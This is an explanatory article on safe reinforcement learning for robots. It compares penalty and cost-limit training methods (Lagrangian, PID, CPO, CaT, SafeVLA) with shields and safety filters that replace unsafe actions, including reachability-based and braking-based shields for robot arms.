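# Post-hoc action correction and preventive constraints in safe reinforcement learning

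## Where in a robot's control loop safety can be enforced

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error without doing harm, either during learning or afterwards. In robotics the harm is usually physical, such as an arm striking a person or a vehicle driving into a wall. Engineers can penalise accidents so that the robot learns to avoid them, let the robot choose freely but change a dangerous choice before it takes effect (post-hoc action correction), or offer the robot only safe choices to begin with (preventive constraints). Each method acts at a different point in the robot's loop of sensing, deciding and moving.

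In reinforcement learning, a robot observes the state of its world, for instance its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, then outputs a motor command or a target speed. The world moves on to a new state and the robot receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to progress on the task. A training algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, so as to maximise

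$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula mentions safety. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast and so becomes more likely to hit something.

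The consequences of an accident depend on whether it happens during training or deployment. During training, the policy has to try actions whose results are not yet known; in deployment, the robot does its job with the trained policy. Most laboratories train in a simulator and then transfer the finished policy to the robot, so crashes during learning do no physical damage. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, argue for learning on the real robot as well, because actuators wear, sensors malfunction and no simulator matches reality exactly. When a robot learns on its own hardware, every intermediate policy has to be safe, including the bad early ones.

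### What a safety requirement asks for

A constraint is a condition the robot must meet, such as keeping half a metre from an obstacle. A violation is a state of the world that breaks it. Much of the literature does not demand that violations never happen, though. It puts a limit on how much they may cost on average. The designer defines a cost $c$, say 1 for a step spent in collision and 0 otherwise, and requires

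$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

for some budget $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and familiar algorithms carry over. But it limits an average. If a run ends at its first collision and discounting plays no role, a budget of 0.01 permits one collision in every hundred runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit that such a constraint gives no assurance about the cost of any single run.

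For many robot tasks that is the wrong requirement. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, to take another example from Zhao and colleagues, and no number of careful releases makes up for one careless one. The matching requirement is a constraint at every step:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le w\quad\text{for every step } t \text{ of every run.}$$

Between the two lies the chance constraint, which caps the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state.

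These formulations are more closely related than they look. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a chance constraint from a cost limit. In a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to the cost and each safe step subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping its expected value at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. Any run that violates safety has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation is also at most $\delta$. Discounting adds an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the cost is instead defined so that it is never negative, a limit of zero allows no violations.

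A cost limit can be arbitrarily strict in theory, but checking it means estimating the average cost from a finite number of runs, and a few hundred runs reveal little about an event that should happen once in a million. A limit on the total cost also doesn't determine which action the robot should refuse at a given moment. A constraint at every step can rule out specific actions, provided something in the control loop checks it.

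How firmly a method backs its requirement is a separate matter. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- Soft constraints enter the training objective. The robot may still try any action, and usually ends up with a safer policy, but without formal assurance. These methods need no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings.
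- Probabilistic guarantees rest on a probabilistic model, often one that an algorithm builds from data. Unsafe actions occasionally slip through.
- Hard guarantees hold during training as well as deployment, because the robot executes only actions that a verification procedure has proved safe.

The same kind of safety requirement can come with different kinds of guarantee. For example, the main safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a high-probability guarantee that an average-cost limit holds in every training episode, which still permits individual bad runs. A hard guarantee depends on a model that covers everything safety-relevant that the robot and its surroundings can do, so it is unavailable where no such model exists. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard enforcement where a single violation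 is catastrophic and soft methods for exploration in simulation, and suggests using the two together.

### Why "not colliding now" is not enough

A cart rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 s to react and can then brake at 2 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 0.1 m. Braking from speed $v$ at rate $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, here 0.25 m. The cart therefore needs 0.35 m to stop.

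If the cart is instead 0.3 m from the wall, it has not collided, so a check on distance alone passes. But only 0.2 m remains when the brakes engage, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) describes as one from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually runs into something forbidden. With instant brakes, the same cart would stop 5 cm short of the wall, so whether a given position and speed are safe depends on the controller's reaction time.

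Speed matters even more than delay, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2 m/s the cart would need 1.2 m to stop, more than three times as much.

A useful notion of safety therefore has to look ahead. The safe set is the set of states from which the robot can keep meeting the constraint, not merely the states that meet it now. For the braking cart, with $d$ the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $\tau$ the reaction time, the safe states are those with

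$$d\ \ge\ v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same boundary without the delay term. The set it encloses is controlled invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one permitted action keeps the robot inside. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller that only avoids failure states one step at a time may eventually reach a state that has not failed but from which failure is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues use "safe set" for the states that satisfy the constraint at present, but here it always means the states from which the robot can keep satisfying it.

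The safe action set follows directly. It contains the actions that keep the robot in the safe set from its present state:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : \text{every possible next state lies in the safe set}\}.$$

An unsafe proposal is an action from the policy that lies outside the set of safe actions. Computing this set exactly is often too hard, so verification procedures use a smaller one. Krasowski and colleagues define a sound procedure as one that never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. Rejecting safe actions leaves the robot with fewer actions to choose from.

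### Four places in one control cycle

In each control cycle, the robot senses the state, the policy proposes an action, the motors execute it, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The braking cart from the earlier example, moving at 1 m/s and 0.4 m from the wall, is still inside the safe set by 5 cm. If it holds its speed for one more 0.1 s cycle, it will be 0.3 m from the wall, too close to stop in time. Holding speed is therefore unsafe, even though the cart would not hit the wall during that cycle.

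Safety can enter before the policy proposes anything. A module works out the safe action set from the current state and the policy picks from what remains: braking hard stays on the list, holding speed does not. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called this placement preemptive. In the formulation of Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the module returns

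$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s)=\{a : \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\},$$

where the risk is the probability of a later violation if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible from then on. If no action passes the threshold, the module offers the least risky ones, which means the threshold no longer holds. This is a preventive constraint in the form of masking. With continuous actions, masking can also stretch or squeeze the policy's whole output range onto the safe action set.

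The next opportunity comes between proposal and execution. The policy outputs "hold 1 m/s", a module checks the proposal against the safe action set, and the motors receive a braking command in its place. Engineers call a module that sits here a safety filter, or a shield. (Shield is also the common name for the preemptive module.) Pranger and Könighofer write it as

$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

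and leave the choice of $f$ to the user. It can be a fixed backup action that bears no relation to the proposal (replacement) or the safe action closest to it (projection). Some systems use both. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches near the proposed action for one that its learned safety estimate accepts, and hands over to a backup policy if the search fails. A filter of this kind can supervise a policy whose inner workings nobody understands, which explains much of its appeal. It does need fresh state estimates and a corrective action that actually exists, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, plus a fallback for the moments when its own computation fails.

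A check before execution can use only the information available at that moment, and robots often carry out an action for some time before choosing the next. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), the policy chooses a new target for a robot arm about 5 times a second. A hand moving at 2 m/s, the paper's assumed speed limit for people, covers 0.4 m in the 0.2 s between choices. Newer robot policies can go longer between choices. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes models that output a chunk of 0.5 to 2 s of motion from a single observation, and the policy receives no new observations while the robot executes all or part of that chunk.

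There is therefore a case for enforcing safety during execution. Thumm and Althoff's shield re-checks the motion about 250 times a second, or some 50 times per policy action. Before the arm executes each short piece of the intended motion, the shield verifies that the arm can still complete a failsafe manoeuvre afterwards, which in this case means braking to a full stop before any person could reach it. If that check fails, the arm carries out the last manoeuvre that passed. The high rate makes the robot less conservative as well as safer, a point that *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) credits to the same work. A shield that checks only once per action must verify the whole 0.2 s in advance, whereas one that checks every 4 ms can let the arm continue and stop it later if necessary. The monitor in *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) can let a robot continue,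 slow it down, or order a protective or an emergency stop, and it picks the least restrictive response that its rules permit at the current level of risk.

The last point at which safety can be enforced is after a violation. When the cart hits the wall, the cost function registers the collision, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that the cart is less likely to hold its speed near a wall. Penalties and cost-limit algorithms work this way. The update may prevent many later collisions, but not the one that prompted it.

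### Two meanings of "after"

The terms "post-hoc", "post-posed" and "post-shield" can be mistaken for descriptions of learning from accidents, because "post" means "after". Post-hoc correction acts after the policy proposes an unsafe action, normally before any violation, whereas penalty methods act after the violation. In the cart example, correction would come before the crash and the penalty after it.

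A filter's overrides should not be counted as safety violations, because the robot never executes the unsafe actions that were proposed. A filter that overrides a thousand proposals in an hour may have allowed no violations, though the overrides may point to a poor policy or an overcautious filter. The violations that a penalty method reports during training did occur, and they are harmless in a simulator but possibly ruinous on hardware. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) states that safe training methods promote constraint satisfaction in expectation, while its filter enforces the constraints at each control step, so long as the filter's optimisation problem has a solution.

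Correction and prevention overlap somewhat. If the robot is already violating a constraint, perhaps because a sensor missed an obstacle, the filter has to bring it back to a safe state. A designer can also subtract reward each time a filter intervenes, so that the policy learns from an unsafe proposal without the robot carrying it out.

### The idealised cart

Braking distances are essential on a real machine, but correction methods are easier to compare on a simpler cart without them. This cart moves along a line, and its action $v$ sets its speed directly and without delay. The action lies between -1 and 1 m/s, with positive values towards the obstacle. The cart must stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle. For now, the obstacle stands still and the cart measures the gap exactly.

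If $d$ is the gap and $\Delta t$ the length of a control step, the gap after one step is $d-v\,\Delta t$. Because this cart can stop at once, every state that meets the constraint is also one from which it can go on meeting it, so the safe set is simply $d\ge 0.5$ m. Its safe action set at such a state is

$$-1\ \le\ v\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{d-0.5}{\Delta t}\right).$$

With a time step of 0.1 s, the cart may move at any speed when the gap is 0.6 m or more. At 0.55 m it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it may only stand still or back away. A proposed approach speed of 0.8 m/s at 0.55 m is unsafe because it would shrink the gap to 0.47 m, below the 0.5 m minimum, but it becomes a violation only if the cart executes it.

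## Learning from violations through penalties and cost limits

The simplest way to teach a robot to avoid violations is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each one, but choosing the size of the penalty is hard.

Suppose the idealised cart earns 10 points for fetching a parcel that lies inside the forbidden half metre, and each trip spends four steps there. At a penalty of 2 points per unsafe step, the trip earns 2 points net, so the highest-scoring policy violates the constraint every time. At 3 points per step, the trip loses 2 points, and the highest-scoring policy leaves the parcel alone. If the parcel were worth 20 points, though, even a penalty of 4 would be too low. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that if a designer multiplies all rewards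 by a constant, the penalty must be multiplied by the same constant.

A very large penalty can also prevent a policy from learning the task. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so many of its trips near the obstacle end in violations, and the training algorithm may settle on a policy that leaves the cart parked. The largest usable penalty varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave trained models fixed penalty weights between 0.3 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that kept the average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two.

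### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers often find it easier to say how much violation they will tolerate than what each violation should cost. A constrained Markov decision process adds the limit $d$ on average cost to the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

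Here $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a penalty problem, except that the training algorithm now searches for the size of the penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats three steps:

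1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, $\hat J_C$.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

Suppose the cart makes runs of 1,000 steps, and each step spent closer than 0.5 m adds 1 to the run's cost. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 60 and the step size is 0.05, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 × (60 − 25) = 1.75. If $\lambda$ was 1 before, each unsafe step now subtracts 2.75 points from the reward. If the next policy averages 20 unsafe steps per run, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25, so it would take seven such updates to undo the first one.

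Like other soft-constraint methods, this one needs only a numerical cost at each step, not a model of the robot or the obstacle. It can therefore train policies that act directly on camera images, for which an exact model is rarely available.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak. Under certain assumptions the method converges to the best policy that meets the limit, but the proofs require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that training may therefore pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Even the final policy is safe only on average. If the limit is set to zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because a non-negative cost cannot fall below the limit. As the multiplier rises, the agent has a stronger incentive to stay parked.

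The designer still has to choose a starting value and a step size for $\lambda$. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the plain update, $\lambda$ is a running total of past excess cost. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and $\lambda$ slowly declines. By the time the cost climbs back to the limit, $\lambda$ is too low to keep it from going over, and the cycle repeats.

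Control engineers know this behaviour from integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues made the connection precise. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. For a constraint that must hold with equality, the learning process follows

$$\ddot{x}+\bigl(A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\dot{x}+\alpha\, g\,\nabla g=0$$

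which resembles the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, with $\alpha$ the step size of $\lambda$. The matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as friction. The plain update has $\beta=0$, so if $A$ supplies little friction, the system swings back and forth. Making $\lambda$ respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one gives a positive $\beta$ and adds friction.

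Their PID update (for proportional, integral and derivative) sets

$$\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is its running total, kept at zero or above, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three gains $K$ are constants. Suppose the cart's cost is 60 and then 30, with a limit of 25. A plain multiplier that starts at zero goes to 1.75 and then up to 2.0, although the policy has almost solved the problem. With $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.05$ and no derivative term, $\lambda$ jumps to 5.25 and then drops to 2.5. The derivative term reacts to rising cost before it reaches the limit.

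In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the proportional term damped the oscillations across a wide range of settings. A very large step size on the plain update also removed them, but it lowered reward because $\lambda$ swung between extremes from one update to the next.

Later results are less clear-cut. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared both updates with the best of 25 fixed multipliers. The table gives the average cost at the end of training for some of the paper's navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets.

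| Task and cost limit | Best fixed $\lambda$ | Plain update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, limit 10 | 3.9 (43.4) | 9.6 (42.4) | 4.1 (41.3) |
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 8.5 (5.8) | 9.1 (6.6) | 27.5 (22.3) |
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 25.5 (23.8) | 25.5 (22.8) | 30.8 (24.7) |
| PointPush1, limit 25 | 28.1 (5.0) | 25.4 (4.4) | 20.4 (5.5) |

No method was consistently best. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the PID version earned more than three times the reward of the plain update, but only by exceeding the limit almost threefold. On PointPush1, it was the only method to stay within the limit. Spoor and colleagues used proportional and integral gains of just 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The poor PID results may therefore be due more to the tuning than to PID control itself.

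Researchers continue to redesign the multiplier update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the plain and PID rules have the form of special cases of this controller. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best response is zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an update that avoids jumps between these two values, and it met the average cost limits in all six test settings.

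### Limiting each policy update

Instead of waiting for a multiplier to catch up, an algorithm can apply the cost limit to every change of the policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[A(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

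The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy $\pi_k$ would on average, and $A_C$ does the same for cost. The algorithm estimates both from runs of the current policy. The last condition keeps the new policy in a trust region, within a distance $\delta$ of the current policy, because the estimates hold only nearby. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that they match the true values and their slopes at the current policy.

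Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the new policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that a single decision of the new policy changes the expected cost in any state. The bound applies during training, when the Lagrangian method has none, but it can be very loose. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the extra term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. A stricter update would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first one is, but its steps are too small to be practical.

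More complex methods have not clearly outperformed simple Lagrangian algorithms. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in Safety Gym in which the Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better.

### Cutting off future reward

Many robot-learning programs end a run when the robot falls over, which deprives the policy of all later reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), turn this habit into a graded penalty. At each step they compute a termination probability

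$$\delta_t=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations and $p_i^{\max}$ is a ceiling that the designer sets. The algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1-\delta_t$. The run itself continues, so the policy can learn to recover. If the cart is 5 cm too close, the largest recent violations are around 10 cm and the ceiling is 0.25, then $\delta_t=0.125$ and all further reward counts for 12.5% less. This works only if rewards are not negative, since otherwise cutting them off would be a benefit.

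Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms, including a torque limit of 3 Nm to protect the motors. On flat ground, the policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a more complicated penalty method, and earned more reward. Ending all future reward at any violation failed completely, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a useful signal. On the real robot, the policies crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A variant that also expressed the walking task as constraints succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

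### Penalising closeness before contact

A penalty for collisions is zero whether the robot misses an obstacle by a millimetre or by a metre. If time is also penalised, the best path around an obstacle almost touches it. The designer can instead make the penalty start some distance away by using a potential field, which treats each obstacle as if it repelled the robot.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars. The policy observed only the position and speed of the arm's tip and the location of the goal. It could learn roughly where the pillars stood, because they were in the same place in every run apart from a drift of up to 15 mm, but it could not observe their radius. At a clearance $\ell$ of less than 8 cm from a pillar's surface, the reward fell by

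$$1.5\left(\frac{0.08-\ell}{0.08}\right)^2$$

per step, with $\ell$ in metres. At 4 cm that is 0.375 points.

Policies trained with this term kept a minimum clearance of 47.9 mm on average, compared with 9.6 mm without it. At the training pillar radius of 30 mm, both reached the goal without collision about equally often, in 94.3% of runs with the term and 92.5% without it. When Hao increased the radius to 55 mm without retraining, the success rates were 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

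A harsher penalty for contact was a poor substitute for the potential field. Hao tested penalties of 5 and 10 points per step, up from 0.2, and the average clearance was 9.9 and 17.3 mm. At the largest radius, only one of ten training runs with the 5-point penalty and two of ten with the 10-point penalty produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time, whereas all thirty runs with the potential field did. Letting the policy observe the pillars did not help much either, since without the field it still collided in 83.1% of runs at the largest radius.

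The extra clearance made the path about 19% longer, and the policies missed some goals at the far edge of the workspace. The policies also cannot observe the pillars' radius, so they do not adjust for thicker pillars, and the clearance fell to 22.9 mm at a radius of 55 mm. In this simulation the arm could pass through the pillars for a small penalty, so the collision rates would not apply directly to a physical robot. A Lagrangian method whose cost depends on clearance might produce a similar margin, but Hao did not test one.

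In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) update a map of distances to the nearest surface as obstacles move. They subtract a penalty that grows steeply as the distance to an obstacle shrinks, and reward changes to the planned motion that point away from obstacles. Combined with guidance towards regions known to be safe, this led to fewer collisions than the baselines on two manipulation tasks. They state that these rewards provide no formal safety guarantee.

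### Training large robot models under a cost limit

Since 2025, researchers have applied cost limits to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Lagrangian method to train such a model on simulated household tasks. They set the limit at 20% of the cost that the same kind of model reached when trained for task success alone. The total cost over three tasks fell by 83.58%. On the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, the cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per run, while the success rate rose from 60.5% to 63.7%. Subtracting the cost directly from the reward reduced the cost only to 18.2 and lowered the success rate to 45%.

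These gains depended on the model encountering many hazards in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without hazards such as narrow corners and fragile objects, its cost on the navigation task was 5.01 instead of 1.85. Because this kind of learning requires violations, *SafeDojo* (2026) gathers them without risk to a real robot by training under a cost limit inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of the robot's actions.

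In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that penalizing average cost makes the policy too cautious everywhere while still leaving some violations. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. Training then optimizes only the task reward in states where the network estimates that it can, and only safety in all others. Across five simulated tasks, the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation was 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA. They report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the costs they list for individual tasks imply about 47%.

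To isolate the effect of the penalty, one ShieldVLA experiment kept the same safety estimate but used it as a Lagrangian penalty in all situations. On a task in which a small wheeled robot crosses a cluttered room, this version had a success rate of 33% and a cost of 7.8, compared with 54% and 6.9 for the version that separated the two goals. Even the better policy failed to complete the task safely in nearly half its runs. Despite its name, ShieldVLA operates without a safety filter, so the robot executes any unsafe action the policy still outputs.

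## Replacing unsafe actions with a backup

Even a policy trained under heavy penalties sometimes proposes an unsafe action. A replacement filter executes the proposed action if it can verify that the action is safe, and otherwise executes a backup action. Krasowski and colleagues define the backup as a function of the state alone, so in a given state the robot does the same thing whether the rejected action was slightly too fast or badly wrong.

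The rule keeps the robot safe indefinitely if the robot starts in a state with at least one verified action and every verified action leads only to states that also have one. The filter needs only one safe action at each step rather than the full set, so with a fixed backup controller, the work per step does not grow with the number of available actions.

### Computing a shield from written requirements

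Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to construct such a filter automatically. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank, which is simpler than a robot but also requires the controller to look ahead. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

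They state these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. With $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "one second later", the formula

$$G\bigl((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\bigr)$$

means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. The construction then runs as follows:

1. Translate the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that enters an error state when the tank breaks a requirement.
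2. Write a second automaton that describes roughly what the tank can do, in this case just the limits on the flows.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller picks the valve setting and the environment picks the next water level. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.

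At run time, the shield allows a proposed action if it leads into the winning region and otherwise replaces it with a fixed action that does. For example, it blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none flow out.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is correct and interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model. Both results depend on the model. If the real tank fills faster than 2 litres per second, the shield no longer guarantees safety, and if the modelled limits are too wide, it will block harmless actions. The policy can reduce the disruption by submitting a ranked list of actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if every action on the list is unsafe.

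*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extends the approach to systems with real-time requirements and adds shields that can return control to the policy after a correction. But these methods need a finite model. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which makes the approach impractical for an arm with six continuously moving joints.

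### A random safe action or a failsafe controller

In the literature, the backup is usually either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller designed in advance. Suppose the idealised cart is 0.55 m from the obstacle, where the safe velocities range from -1 to 0.5 m/s, and the policy proposes 0.8 m/s. A failsafe controller might stop the cart. A safe action chosen uniformly at random would send it backwards two times out of three, and the average velocity over all safe actions would be -0.25 m/s.

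Random replacement exposes a policy in training to many different safe actions, but it requires a quick way to find them. When time is short or the environment is complex, a failsafe controller may be the only feasible option. Some methods combine the two. Krasowski and colleagues describe one by Shao and colleagues (2021) that samples several actions near the rejected action, executes the closest one that passes the safety check, and uses a failsafe action if none does.

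### The best possible escape

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes both the safe set and the best backup action for every state in it. The method treats safety as a contest between the controller and all the disturbances that might push the robot towards failure. Each state gets a value

$$V(s)=\max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden state. The value is the closest the robot will ever come to failure if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. The safe set contains the states with $V(s)\ge 0$.

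If we ignore reaction time, the best control for the cart with brakes is to brake fully, which gives $V=d-v^2/(2b)$. At 1 m/s and 0.4 m from the wall, a cart whose brakes deliver 2 m/s² stops with 15 cm to spare. If worn brakes might deliver only 1.5 m/s², the worst case leaves under 7 cm.

In the version by Fisac and colleagues (2019), which Krasowski and colleagues summarise, the policy acts freely inside the safe set. At the boundary, the filter replaces the policy's action with the optimal control, which steers the robot back inside. Fisac and colleagues argue that in uncertain real environments, moving away from danger as fast as possible works better than executing the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, because a small error in the model is then less likely to matter.

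The drawback is the amount of computation, because the usual approach stores $V$ on a grid that covers every combination of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a cart with a position and a speed needs 10,000 grid points, and a system with four variables needs 100 million. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so it would need $10^{24}$. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four state variables. Other methods scale much better because they enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, but these shapes cannot represent every set.

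### Braking as a backup

The shield that Thumm and Althoff built for robot arms avoids computing the full safe set, because it checks only a short piece of motion and the emergency stop after it. Each 4 ms cycle goes through these steps:

1. Take the next 4 ms of the intended motion and append a failsafe manoeuvre that brakes the arm to a stop along the same path.
2. Compute all the space the person could occupy before the arm has stopped. This calculation uses the measured positions of the person's joints, the possible measurement error and a speed limit of 2 m/s for every joint.
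3. Enclose the motion of each arm link over the same period in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The person's body is also represented by capsules, because a computer can test two capsules for overlap very quickly.
4. If no arm capsule meets a human capsule, execute the 4 ms of intended motion and store the new failsafe manoeuvre. Otherwise, follow the last manoeuvre that passed.

A check takes 0.5 ms on average. After the arm begins to brake, the shield keeps checking new combinations and lets the arm resume as soon as one passes, so the arm need not come to a complete stop.

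The shield's failsafe manoeuvre may use a joint acceleration of 10 rad/s², compared with less than 2 rad/s² in ordinary motion, and may change acceleration far more abruptly. From the top speed of 2 rad/s, a joint stops in about 0.23 s under these emergency limits but would need about 1.13 s under the ordinary ones. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in the shorter time and 2.3 m in the longer, so with gentle braking the arm could hardly ever move at full speed while anyone was in the room.

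### Why one stop is enough

The safety proof is an induction over control cycles. Suppose the shield holds a verified failsafe manoeuvre at the start of a cycle. If the new combination passes the check, the arm moves one step and the shield holds the new manoeuvre. If it fails, the arm follows the old manoeuvre, which is still valid because the earlier prediction covered everything the person could have done in the meantime. Either way, the shield holds a verified manoeuvre at the start of the next cycle. The first cycle satisfies the condition because the arm begins at rest. Since every manoeuvre ends at rest, the guarantee has no time limit, although each check covers only a fraction of a second.

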